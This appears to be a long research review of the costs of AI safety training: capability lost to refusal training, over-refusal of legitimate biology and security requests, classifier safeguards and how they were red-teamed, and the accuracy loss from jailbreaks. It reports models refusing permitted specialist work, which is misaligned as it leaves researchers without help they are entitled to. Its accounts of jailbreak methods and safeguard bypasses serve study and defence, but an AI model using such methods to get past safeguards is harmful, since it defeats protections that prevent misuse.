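Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) partly checked these results in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They trained s1.1-32B on the same direct refusals and got nearly the same drop on GPQA, from 60.1% to 35.4%. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 92.6% to 74.4%, less than half the drop that Huang and colleagues had reported. The second paper confirms a large loss but leaves its size in some doubt, and it is not an independent replication because Tiansheng Huang worked on both.

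### How safety training can lower ability

The simplest explanation is forgetting. A model uses the same parameters for many tasks, but a gradient calculated from refusal examples reflects only refusals. If an update makes refusing more likely but a correct step of algebra less likely, nothing in the refusal data corrects the loss. These small losses add up over the training. This would explain why OpenLLaMA's translation kept getting worse as its reward rose, and why mixing in pretraining text helped InstructGPT. It would also explain how reasoning training could undo s1.1-32B's refusals and refusal training could then undo its reasoning.

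Reasoning models may also be unusually easy to damage with short examples. They solve hard problems by writing many steps, each building on the ones before. DirectRefusal has 1,000 examples in which the reasoning ends almost immediately, and the model is trained on each one five times. If the model learns to cut its reasoning short in general, it will answer a competition problem before working it out. Training on SafeChain's longer responses does less damage, which fits this explanation.

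Some of the lost accuracy may be misplaced caution. Xie and colleagues found that models trained on direct refusals kept repeating stock phrases from the training data, such as "I should not answer this question". They think this is why the models' answers to mathematics problems shared so few words with their answers from before the training. If so, the models sometimes treated mathematics problems as harmful requests. They might still have the skill to solve these problems, but a student who asked for help would not get a solution.

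The loss of capability may also depend on who wrote the training data. Training a model to imitate text changes its parameters to make that text more likely. Text written by another model in a different style requires larger changes than text resembling the model's own, and those changes can affect its writing on every subject. Huang and colleagues suspected this because reasoned refusals written by a larger DeepSeek model had done so little harm to the smaller DeepSeek model trained on them. However, the smaller model also learned less from those refusals, as its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

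Xie and colleagues tested the idea on s1.1-7B, a smaller model in the same family. They first varied the number of direct refusals in the training data. As they added more, the model's answers to mathematics problems looked less like its original answers, and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. They then used 600 refusals and had the model rewrite some of them in its own words. As the rewritten share rose from none to all, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. The two experiments seem to give different scores for the same condition, 600 refusals with none rewritten, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

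The rewriting experiment is better evidence than the correlation because it changes the training data directly. A model that gets worse at mathematics will write different answers to mathematics problems whatever the cause, so a correlation between the two doesn't help much in identifying it. But rewriting probably also made the short, fixed reasoning longer and more varied. If so, the experiment can't separate the effect of an unfamiliar style from the effect of abrupt reasoning. Another dataset in the study, R1-ACT, suggests that abruptness doesn't fully explain the loss. Its responses work through the problem, the possible harm and the solution in turn, and training on them still lowered s1.1-7B's average accuracy from 57.8% to 21.1%.

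### Methods that reduce the loss

Xie and colleagues turned the rewriting into a method called distribution-grounded refinement. The developer takes an existing set of safe responses and asks the model to be trained to put both the reasoning and the final response in its own words. If a rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens, or the model comments on the rewriting task instead of doing it, a filter restores the original text. Training then proceeds as usual.

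Before safety training, s1.1-7B averaged 57.8% on four tests of reasoning and knowledge and gave safe responses to 38.3% of harmful requests. The table shows its scores after training on three datasets, with either the original or the rewritten responses.

| Dataset | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, rewritten | Safe responses, original | Safe responses, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
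| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting recovered most of the loss for DirectRefusal and more than half of it for R1-ACT, but only a little for STAR-1. Even in the best result, the model ended about a sixth less accurate than it started. In the larger model, s1.1-32B, average accuracy fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original direct refusals and to 60.1% with rewritten ones. Some of the improvement came with a loss of safety. On WildJailbreak, a set of harmful requests that includes disguised ones, the larger model responded safely 82.0% of the time with rewriting and 91.6% without it.

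Results improved further when Xie and colleagues combined the rewritten data with QLoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of extra parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model then gave safe responses to 98.7% of harmful requests and averaged 59.2% on the reasoning tests, slightly above its original score. QLoRA with the original data had no effect on the three main safety scores, which suggests that the model learned nothing from that training run. Comparing the two datasets under QLoRA is therefore not very informative, but training on the rewritten data still made the model much safer with no measured loss in reasoning.

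Safety training may also use more data than it needs. Training on only ten examples from DirectRefusal raised the share of safe responses from 38.3% to 89.3%. Xie and colleagues conclude that the model already had the knowledge to recognise harmful requests, and that the training mainly activated it. But training on so few examples also made the model refuse many harmless requests, so it isn't enough on its own.

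*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a training method that limits how much each step can change the model. In its experiments on aligning models with human preferences, ordinary training severely lowered scores on general tests of mathematics, knowledge and science, and the limited method lowered them less.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu et al., 2026) uses reinforcement learning instead of imitation. Another model grades each response on whether the reasoning considers safety, whether any part of the response is harmful, whether the reasoning and the answer agree, and whether the answer offers useful alternatives. The training also includes mathematics, programming and general problems, and harmless requests that look harmful.

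SAVeR² deals with conflicts between safety and reasoning at every step of training. It calculates one gradient from the safety examples, g_s, and another from the reasoning examples, g_r. If the two are compatible, it uses both. If they conflict, meaning that their inner product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is negative, it replaces the safety gradient with

g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ ÷ ‖g_r‖²) × g_r

SAVeR² removes the part of the safety change that works directly against reasoning. For example, in a model with two parameters, training on the reasoning examples might raise the first parameter by 1 and leave the second alone, while training on the safety examples would lower the first by 2 and raise the second by 3. SAVeR² would drop the decrease in the first parameter and keep the increase in the second.

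Sun and colleagues prove that, with this correction, only second-order effects can cause a loss. These effects come from taking steps of a finite size, and they shrink as the steps get smaller. The guarantee covers only reasoning of the kind in the training data, not skills that the data leave out. SAVeR² also favours reasoning examples that conflict least with safety, which preserves more of the safety training but may leave the skills that conflict most with the least protection.

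The measured losses in capability were small. In a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average score on mathematics, programming and knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8. That second average rose slightly in models with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters. But the 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8 to 33.7, so the paper's claim of "eliminating the safety tax" is too strong.

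The choice of baseline can also hide a loss in capability. SAVeR² gives a model extra reasoning training along with the safety training, and the published scores compare the result with the model before either. If the reasoning training alone would have raised the average by 3 points, an unchanged average would mean that the safety training had cancelled that gain. This matters little to a user who only wants to know whether the new model is worse than the old one, but more to a developer, who could have put the whole effort into reasoning.

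The 7-billion-parameter model scored 92.8 on MATH500 before any of this training and 93.1 after the full method. When either the gradient correction or the reasoning examples were removed, it scored 90.6, only about 2 points below where it started. Its LiveCodeBench score fell further without the reasoning examples, to 30.1. Huang and colleagues saw a much larger drop with direct refusals.

### Do these losses apply to the strongest models?

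The experiments with the largest capability losses differ from frontier training. Huang and colleagues trained a finished model only on safety examples, a procedure they call a simplified version of a real developer's process. They quote DeepSeek's account of its R1 model, which says the last stage of training worked on helpfulness and harmlessness while "simultaneously refining its reasoning capabilities". GPT-4's training likewise rewarded good answers to ordinary requests as well as refusals of harmful ones. When training covers both reasoning and refusing, a change that damages reasoning lowers the model's score, so training discourages it.

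The method matters even for models of the same size. Training on STAR-1 lowered s1.1-7B's average accuracy by 17 points in Xie and colleagues' tests, but lowered the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's by only 4 points in Sun and colleagues' tests, which were partly different. Two standard forms of reinforcement learning, with a single reward for safe responses and no special protection for reasoning, also lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy by less than 4 points. So the very large losses seem to come from particular combinations of model, data and method, rather than from safety training in general.

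Larger models probably lose less capability in safety training, but they still lose some. After training on the original direct refusals, s1.1-7B's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 81.4% to 10.2%, while s1.1-32B's fell from 92.6% to 74.4%. On GPQA the larger model lost more points, partly because the smaller one fell to 25.8%, about what guessing would score on four-option questions, and couldn't fall much further.

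Sun and colleagues also applied SAVeR² to the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.6 to 85.3, a relative loss of about 1.5%. Its rate of safe answers on one benchmark rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and its reasoning correctly identified the risks about twice as often. Among these experiments, this is the best evidence that the newer methods work on very large models. However, MMLU depends much less on long reasoning than competition mathematics does, so it could miss the kind of damage that Huang and colleagues found.

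GPT-4's exam scores are reassuring, but they don't show the effect of refusal training alone. OpenAI compared the base model with one that had received all of its later training, including training to follow instructions. If learning to follow instructions had raised the exam average by 3 points and learning to refuse had lowered it by 2.7, the result would have been the same small gain of 0.3 points that was observed. A cleaner test would compare a helpful-only version of a model with the released version on the same questions, since they would differ mainly in their refusals.

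Averages can also hide losses in narrow areas. Most exam and mathematics questions are far from anything a developer wants a model to refuse. Damage would be more likely in subjects such as virology and computer security, where harmless and harmful questions draw on the same knowledge. Researchers who trained models to refuse one subject found that the models kept their ability in others, which is reassuring for most users but not for those who work in the refused subject. A model can also refuse a virologist's question without having lost any ability.

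For a frontier model with well-mixed training, a 2% general performance loss is a plausible assumption, and may even be too high. Smaller developers are the most likely to face a large alignment tax. A company that downloads an open-weight reasoning model and adds a quick round of refusal training is doing roughly what Huang and colleagues did. The model could lose a tenth of its accuracy, or half, which would give the company a strong reason to skip the safety training.

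## How often does safety training refuse legitimate requests?

Current models refuse few everyday requests, but some refuse a large share of legitimate requests in biology and computer security. In 2026 tests of such requests, refusal rates ranged from zero to more than 90%, depending on the model and the task. The 0.5% over-refusal rate in the earlier example is therefore plausible for most people, but far too low an estimate for a protein designer using one of the stricter models.

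Many refusals of legitimate requests come from safeguard classifiers rather than from the model's training. The user gets no answer either way, and most tests count both kinds of refusal together.

### Why models refuse harmless requests

A model can't check who is asking or why, so it has to infer the purpose of a request from the text of the conversation, and harmful and harmless requests often use the same words. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a running program. But the question starts like one about killing an animal, and many requests that a model should refuse also start with "how to kill".

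Refusal training can make models refuse more legitimate requests. Suppose the training data contain a thousand requests with the word "kill", nearly all paired with refusals. The model can then do well in training by refusing whenever the word appears, regardless of what the person wants. That shortcut would fail only on harmless requests that contain the same word and are paired with helpful answers.

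*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes many cases of open-weight models refusing legitimate requests. Meta's Llama-3-8B refused to help set up a website for debatable content with a focus on free speech. When someone wrote that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish, it replied that it could not provide a response that might seem discriminatory. A later version, Llama-3.1-8B, refused about 16% of the harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. Refusals meant to protect a group from abuse can make a model less useful to members of that group.

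Even the order in which a request lists two options can affect whether it is refused. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked models to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. In a task about autonomy, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the certain outcome came first. The older Claude Opus 5 never refused. The refusals came from a safety filter that gives no reasons, so their cause is unknown, but the options were the same in both orders.

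### How researchers measure over-refusal

XSTest, the first test set made to measure over-refusal, has 250 handwritten prompts in ten categories. The prompts are safe but resemble unsafe ones. OR-Bench extended the idea to 80,000 prompts. Researchers usually have another language model judge whether each response is a refusal, since a polite partial answer can be hard to classify.

Recent models answer nearly everything in the older test sets. Jordan (2026) found this in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, which tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Jordan counted blocks by the providers' classifiers separately, so users may go without an answer somewhat more often than this result suggests.

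Newer tests cover situations that short, isolated questions miss. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) includes multi-turn conversations and found false refusals especially common in them. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) includes legitimate security questions, which a model should answer, alongside harmful ones.

### Everyday requests and specialist work

Anthropic reported "very low rates of over-refusal" for Claude Fable 5 on harmless prompts related to its general usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. That is the developer's own assessment, but it fits Jordan's finding about the older test sets. But the independent testing firm Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of specialist questions on biology and cybersecurity, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

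*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful comparison in biology. It contains 47 sets of three requests, mostly about designing or analysing proteins. The requests in each set differ only in the target protein. One might concern an ordinary human protein, another a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and the third a bacterial toxin. If a model answers one request in a set and refuses another, the target is the likely reason.

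Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models the same 141 requests, and refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. A third of the requests were benign, so the strictest model must have refused more than four-fifths of the benign ones. At the other extreme, three models failed to refuse even the 15 additional requests that the study included because every model should refuse them.

A model's provider predicted refusals much better than its country of origin did. Of the refusals from Anthropic's models, 99.8% carried the same reason code, which suggests that a general rule in Anthropic's service produced them, rather than a separate judgement about each request. Changing the instructions given to the model made little difference to the refusal rates of Anthropic's models, but changed those of the other models tested by 27 to 87 percentage points.

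In computer security, *GlobeBench* (2026) tested how well models simulate a computer environment in text. Four Claude models refused between 41% and 80% of the items, nearly always because of restrictions on cyber content, while no other provider's model refused any. Opus 5.5 scored 45% on the items it answered, but about 26% if refusals count as failures. That drop is far larger than the 2% performance loss assumed earlier.

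These rates don't hold for all work in the two fields. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) gave models 1,490 requests about laboratory protocols. Claude Opus 5 and three GPT-5.6 models refused none of them, and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 7.1%. But Opus 5 refused 64% of the items in *GlobeBench*, so a single over-refusal rate for a model means very little without a description of the requests it was tested on.

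### Do models that refuse more also protect better?

Al Hasan and Biswas measured how often 21 open-weight models refused harmless requests and how often they gave harmful answers to harmful ones. The two rates were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of −0.03. These are some of their results on OR-Bench.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests that got a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
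| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Qwen-2.5-7B did well at both answering harmless requests and refusing harmful ones. Airavata-7B, an Indian model, refused two-fifths of the harmless requests and still gave harmful answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones. A high refusal rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe.

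The near-zero correlation may be partly due to noisy measurements, since random errors in one measure pull a correlation towards zero. The two models that Al Hasan and Biswas used as judges agreed closely on which responses were refusals but much less on which were harmful. OR-Bench had found that, across 32 models, safer ones tended to refuse harmless requests more often.

The two findings are compatible because making a classifier stricter blocks more harmful and harmless requests alike, while a better classifier can block more of the harmful ones and fewer of the harmless ones. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found both effects in reasoning models. SafeChain, the set of reasoned refusals mentioned earlier, led to few refusals of harmless requests but gave limited protection. A method called R2D gave strong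 protection but led to many more refusals of harmless requests. Training the model to decide whether a request is safe before it starts reasoning gave a better balance, though the model still refused some harmless requests.

Weidener and colleagues measure that balance with Youden's J, which here is the share of risky requests that a model refuses minus the share of benign ones it refuses. A model that refuses 95% of risky requests and 90% of benign ones has a J of 0.05, while one that refuses 80% and 5% has a J of 0.75. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest J in their test, 0.787, but ranked seventh by how often it refused. J counts every refusal of a risky version as correct, though many scientists study toxins for good reasons.

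### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI used a method called deliberative alignment to train its reasoning models o1 and o3 to reason about a written policy. OpenAI gives an existing reasoning model a request, the policy for that kind of content and an instruction to consult it, then records the reasoning and the answer. A second model, which also has the policy, filters out unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the new model on the remaining examples without the policy in the prompt, so the model has to learn the rules and apply them from memory. After that, OpenAI trains the model further with reinforcement learning.

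A model that reasoned this way could work out that stopping a computer program harms nobody. But it still had to either comply or refuse, and its choice depended heavily on what the request seemed to be for. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two requests for the same technical details about pyrotechnics, worded differently. o3 answered one in full and refused the other, so its refusal inconvenienced one user without keeping the information from anyone else.

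Their alternative, which OpenAI used in GPT-5, is to train the model on whether its answer is safe. The model learns to answer fully when that is harmless, to give only general information when the details would be dangerous, and to refuse when even general information would be dangerous, explaining why and suggesting something safer. OpenAI also changed its policy on wrongdoing, which now depends on whether a response would materially help somebody cause harm. For example, the model can describe car thieves' common methods in broad terms but can't give instructions for stealing a car.

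During reinforcement learning, each response gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and its reward is

r = h × s

Suppose a researcher asks a question whose full answer would be dangerous. The full answer might score h = 1 for helpfulness but s = 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal with s = 1 and h = 0.1 gets a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that points to official guidance, with s = 1 and h = 0.6, gets 0.6, so training favours it. The explanation can score well without giving the details because helpfulness can be indirect.

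Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The version trained on safe completions was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on the rest. It was slightly more helpful on benign and dual-use requests, and over one point more helpful on malicious ones, on a four-point scale. Only answers judged safe received a helpfulness score, so the gain on malicious requests came from warnings and safer alternatives rather than from giving malicious users what they wanted.

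Human reviewers agreed. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they found the new version's response more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained version's 30% of the time. They rated 90% of the new version's responses as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained version's. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two versions were equally safe, and the new version scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

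Safe completion avoids the extra computing needed to run a separate classifier while the model is answering. Yuan and colleagues measured helpfulness instead of counting refusals, so the benefit is hard to compare with the classifiers' refusal rates. A general explanation may also satisfy a student or a reviewer but be no more useful than a refusal to a virologist who already knows the basics and needs the details.

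### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are safeguards based on a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explaining school chemistry but forbids helping somebody acquire restricted chemicals. A helpful-only model writes sample requests and answers for each category, and Anthropic trains one classifier on the requests and another on the answers. The answer classifier updates its estimate of harm with every token and stops the answer if the estimate gets too high.

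Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that the first system to face outside attackers was far too strict for real use, refusing about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Around 183 active participants spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a way past the system that works on most of the dangerous questions in a field. None of them got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave.

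A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, was much more practical. It blocked 95% of computer-generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model's own safety training. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, and increased the computing needed to answer by 23.7%. Human attackers had not targeted this version, so the 95% figure is weaker evidence of protection than the earlier trial.

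Much of the improvement came from teaching the classifiers what to allow. In a separate experiment, adding the harmless categories to the training data improved protection by more than 40%. Examples of legitimate chemistry probably help a classifier tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so it can be strict about the harmful ones without blocking as many of the others.

Chemists face more refusals than the average over all traffic suggests. In a sample of ordinary users' conversations about chemistry, the model refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers wrongly blocked 26% of graduate-level chemistry questions from GPQA, the science test mentioned earlier, compared with 1.5% on an easier chemistry test. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection, so some of the wrongful blocking may disappear as the technology improves.

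Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) then redesigned the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first had one classifier read each answer together with the request, which improved protection but took more computing. To reduce the computing, they added a lighter check that screens traffic first. In the final version, this check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and blocking then depends on the two scores combined.

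| System | Computing, relative to the older system | Serious vulnerabilities found per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer read together | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage check | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final version's clearest gain is in computation. If the older system added about 23.7% to the computation needed to answer, as Sharma and colleagues found, the final version would add less than 1%. The refusal rate improved less than Cunningham and colleagues suggest by comparing their 0.05% with the 2025 paper's 0.38%. Their own version of the older system refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

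The final version also seems to protect well against attacks. About 1,700 hours of attacks on it turned up one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Attackers succeeded once in 198,000 attempts, compared with five times in 569,000 against the two-stage version, but these are too few successes to show that the final version is safer. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with considerable effort.

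Hardly anyone would notice a refusal rate of 0.05%, or one in 2,000 requests, if refusals were spread evenly, but they aren't. In a hypothetical case where one request in 200 concerned advanced chemistry or biology and every refusal fell on those, 10% of the specialists' requests would be refused. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

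### What refusals cost biologists and security researchers

Better classifiers can learn that it is fine to kill a Python process, but they can't resolve dual-use requests in the same way, because the same answer serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. Like a nurse and a poisoner, a security tester and an intruder can ask for the same thing, such as a working demonstration of a software flaw.

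Companies have made opposite choices about such requests. In 2026 the safety nonprofit SaferAI tested several leading models on offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the tasks in either field.

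SaferAI's result shows how differently the models respond to such tasks, but not how many of Opus 4.7's refusals were mistakes, because a real attacker might have sent the same tasks. Refusals can also hinder safety research, since an evaluator can't measure how dangerous a model's abilities are if the model refuses the tasks that test them.

Refusals are more disruptive when biologists use a model to run a whole workflow, such as predicting a protein's structure, designing a new protein and calling other software to test it. When a chatbot refuses, the user loses one answer, but Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal at any step of a workflow ends the entire run. If a workflow had 20 steps and the model had an independent 5% chance of refusing each, only 36% of runs would finish. In an earlier test of six leading models with standard protein-design software, three refused every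 task.

Weidener and colleagues, who work at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, also ran into this problem in practice. Within the same week, one provider's model gave useful answers to requests their field considers routine, while another's refused them outright. Researchers may therefore have to choose a model based on which requests it will answer instead of how good it is.

Most of the evidence about security work comes from people who test models rather than people who defend networks. One exception is Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. This shows that a model that rarely refuses can be valuable to a defender, but not that other models had refused to help.

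Some refusals leave the user with a weaker answer rather than none. When a request triggered Fable 5's safeguards, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 could answer instead. The testing firm Artificial Analysis saw this on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. The user loses less than with a full refusal, but the difference between the two models may matter most on the hardest problems.

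Professionals can switch to another provider, just as attackers can. If Claude refuses a biologist's request and Mistral answers it as well as Claude would have, the biologist loses only a few minutes. The loss is larger if the alternative is weaker, or if an employer allows only certain models. Developers could avoid some of these losses by checking who their users are.

### When the cost is worth paying

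The best defence of these refusals is that many mistaken refusals can be worth accepting to make a very large harm slightly less likely. Because Claude Fable 5.1 was better at cyber tasks, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless uses "out of an abundance of caution". Anthropic also reported fewer mistaken blocks than Fable 5 had at launch. In *GlobeBench*, the refusal rate fell from 80% for Fable 5 to 41% for Fable 5.1.

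Suppose stricter safeguards block 10,000 legitimate biology requests a year, and each refusal costs a researcher $50 in lost time, for a total of $500,000. If the misuse they guard against would do $10 billion of damage, the safeguards are worthwhile if they reduce its yearly probability by at least 1 in 20,000. If they instead guard against a fraud that costs its victim $10,000, they would have to prevent at least 50 frauds a year. So a refusal rate that is reasonable for preventing biological weapons may be too high for preventing petty crime.

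Nobody can measure a change of one in 20,000 in the probability of a catastrophe, so people who disagree about it can look at the same refusal rates and reach opposite conclusions. Weidener and colleagues consider it an open question whether strict biology filters prevent meaningful uplift or mostly hinder research.

The $50 figure could also be much too low, because a blocked request might have led to a vaccine, or to a repair for a flaw that an attacker later uses. In those cases, refusals increase the danger they are supposed to reduce. The benefit of refusing is also smaller if attackers can get the same help from GLM-5.2.

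Extra refusals are justified only if they stop more of the dangerous requests. In *RefusalBench*, Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions. It refused more of researchers' harmless requests but was no better at detecting dual-use ones.

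## Do people who get past a model's refusals receive worse answers?

People who get past a model's refusals often receive worse answers, but how much worse depends on the jailbreak and the model. Researchers tested eight jailbreaks in 2025 and found that the loss of accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 92%. In a larger test in 2026, the average loss was 33% for a small Claude model and 8% for the strongest one tested, which lost only about 2% with the best jailbreak. The 30% jailbreak tax in the earlier example is therefore too high for a skilled attacker asking a strong model questions, though it may be too low for one who wants the model to carry out a long project.

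### Why harmful answers are hard to grade

Only an expert can judge whether instructions for a weapon are any good, and nobody can safely test them by following them. Researchers also usually have nothing to compare the answer with, so they can't tell whether a poor answer is due to the jailbreak or to the limits of the model's abilities. To find out, they need a helpful-only version of the same model, which few outsiders can get.

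Many researchers counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can be misleading. An earlier paper had reported that one jailbreak worked on GPT-4 43% of the time, and had printed the start of an answer that looked like bomb-making instructions. When Souly and colleagues repeated the attack and read the answers to the end, they found them mostly vacuous or incoherent.

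Using another language model as the grader solves only part of the problem. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, collected 154 answers in which models, instead of refusing, gave a harmful-looking answer with deliberate mistakes. Five grading methods accepted between 57% and 96% of these as successful jailbreaks. Their own method breaks an answer into steps, checks each step against web sources and then checks whether the steps come in a workable order. It still accepted 42%. On three of four public benchmarks, it rejected between 22% and 51% of the answers already counted as successes.

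*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) also finds that the usual grading methods overstate how often jailbreaks succeed. It sorts non-refusals into irrelevant, unhelpful, incorrect and successful answers. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used a panel of five judge models and counted a jailbreak as successful only if at least four agreed. A panel reduces random mistakes, but if all five models lack expertise in toxins, they can make the same mistakes. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that even a good score measures how well an answer meets the grader's criterion, not how much harm somebody could do with it.

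### Making a model refuse arithmetic

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both difficulties by using questions that models normally answer and whose answers are known, such as sums. They made models refuse these questions, then tried to jailbreak them. This let them check the jailbroken models' answers and compare them with those of the original models, which don't refuse.

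The experiments used 1,000 school mathematics problems, competition problems at several levels of difficulty, and 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biology related to biosecurity. The simplest way to make a model refuse was to give it a standing instruction not to answer questions on the subject. With this instruction, Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, refused 99.6% of the school problems. When it was instead trained on questions paired with refusals, it refused 95.5%.

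Neither of these is a developer's real safety training, so the team also reworded school problems in alarming terms. A sum about apples might become one about bombs, with the same numbers and answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, refused 92.8% of the reworded problems without any special preparation.

Strange wording might by itself make a math problem harder. As a control, the team reworded the problems again in harmless but equally odd terms, such as unicorns and magic potions, and kept an alarming problem only if the model could solve its harmless version. Llama 3.1 405B solved 95.1% of the ordinary school problems but only 52.0% of the harmless rewordings. If the team had compared the alarming problems with the ordinary ones, it would probably have blamed jailbreaks for errors caused by the rewording.

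Nikolić and colleagues define the jailbreak tax as

JTax = (BaseUtil − JailUtil) ÷ BaseUtil

BaseUtil is the share of questions that the original model answers correctly, before anyone makes it refuse. JailUtil is the share that the jailbroken model gets right of the questions it answers. Because JailUtil leaves out refusals, a jailbreak that rarely works can still have a low tax.

Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the school problems. The most damaging jailbreak cost it about 91% of that accuracy, so it must have solved only about 8.5% of the problems it answered:

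(93.9 − 8.5) ÷ 93.9 ≈ 0.91

Someone who used this jailbreak would have received wrong answers to more than 90% of problems, compared with about 6% without it.

The tax can't rise that high on the multiple-choice biology questions. The same model scored 79.2% on those, and guessing among four options would score 25%, so even a jailbreak that erased all the model's knowledge of biology would show a tax of only about 68%. A moderate tax on a multiple-choice test can therefore reflect a large loss of knowledge.

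### What the eight jailbreaks cost

The jailbreaks that barely reduced accuracy left the question unchanged, while the most damaging ones changed how the request was presented. One of these was instructed to preserve the question's essential information, but it still reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on the hardest competition problems by more than 40%.

Accuracy fell less when the refusals came from real safety training. On math problems worded to sound alarming, the worst jailbreak reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy by up to 26%, which would take it from 56.5% to about 42%. Some jailbreaks got the model to answer more than 99% of the time, so counting refusals alone would have suggested that the safeguards had failed completely.

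Nikolić and colleagues found nothing that predicted the size of the tax. Jailbreaks with similar success rates had very different taxes. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters lost similar amounts of accuracy. Losses weren't consistently larger on harder problems, and two of the most damaging jailbreaks reduced accuracy most on school mathematics.

The refusal training itself did not clearly hurt performance on other subjects. After learning to refuse mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.6% on humanities and social science questions, up from 83.6%. After learning to refuse biology, it scored 87.0% on the easiest competition mathematics, down from 88.5%.

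### Why the loss falls mostly on unskilled attackers

No jailbreak could have restored mathematical ability that safety training had destroyed. Some jailbreaks recovered nearly all of the model's ability, so it was still there, and the losses under the other jailbreaks came from getting past the refusals.

The jailbreak tax probably affects beginners more than skilled attackers. A skilled attacker can choose a jailbreak that preserves accuracy and will often recognise a wrong answer, while a beginner is more likely to use the first one that gets a reply and may not notice when a confident reply is wrong. This is an inference from how the methods performed, since Nikolić and colleagues didn't compare beginners with experts.

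Some of the jailbreaks that reduced accuracy only slightly were of little use to an outsider. Two required control over the model's system prompt or parameters, which an ordinary user of a hosted model doesn't have. Another got Llama 3.1 70B to answer fewer than 20% of the biology questions. So in 2025, an attacker on a hosted model might have had to choose between a jailbreak that usually worked and one that kept the answers accurate.

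On the other hand, skill matters less once somebody has published a good jailbreak that others can copy. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that safeguards "failed to meaningfully impede" novices, whose results with a model often reached expert level or better. This is a reason not to assume that safeguards at least stop amateurs. But the tasks were dual-use, and models refuse those much less consistently than openly malicious requests, so the study doesn't prove that beginners get past firm refusals as easily as experts do.

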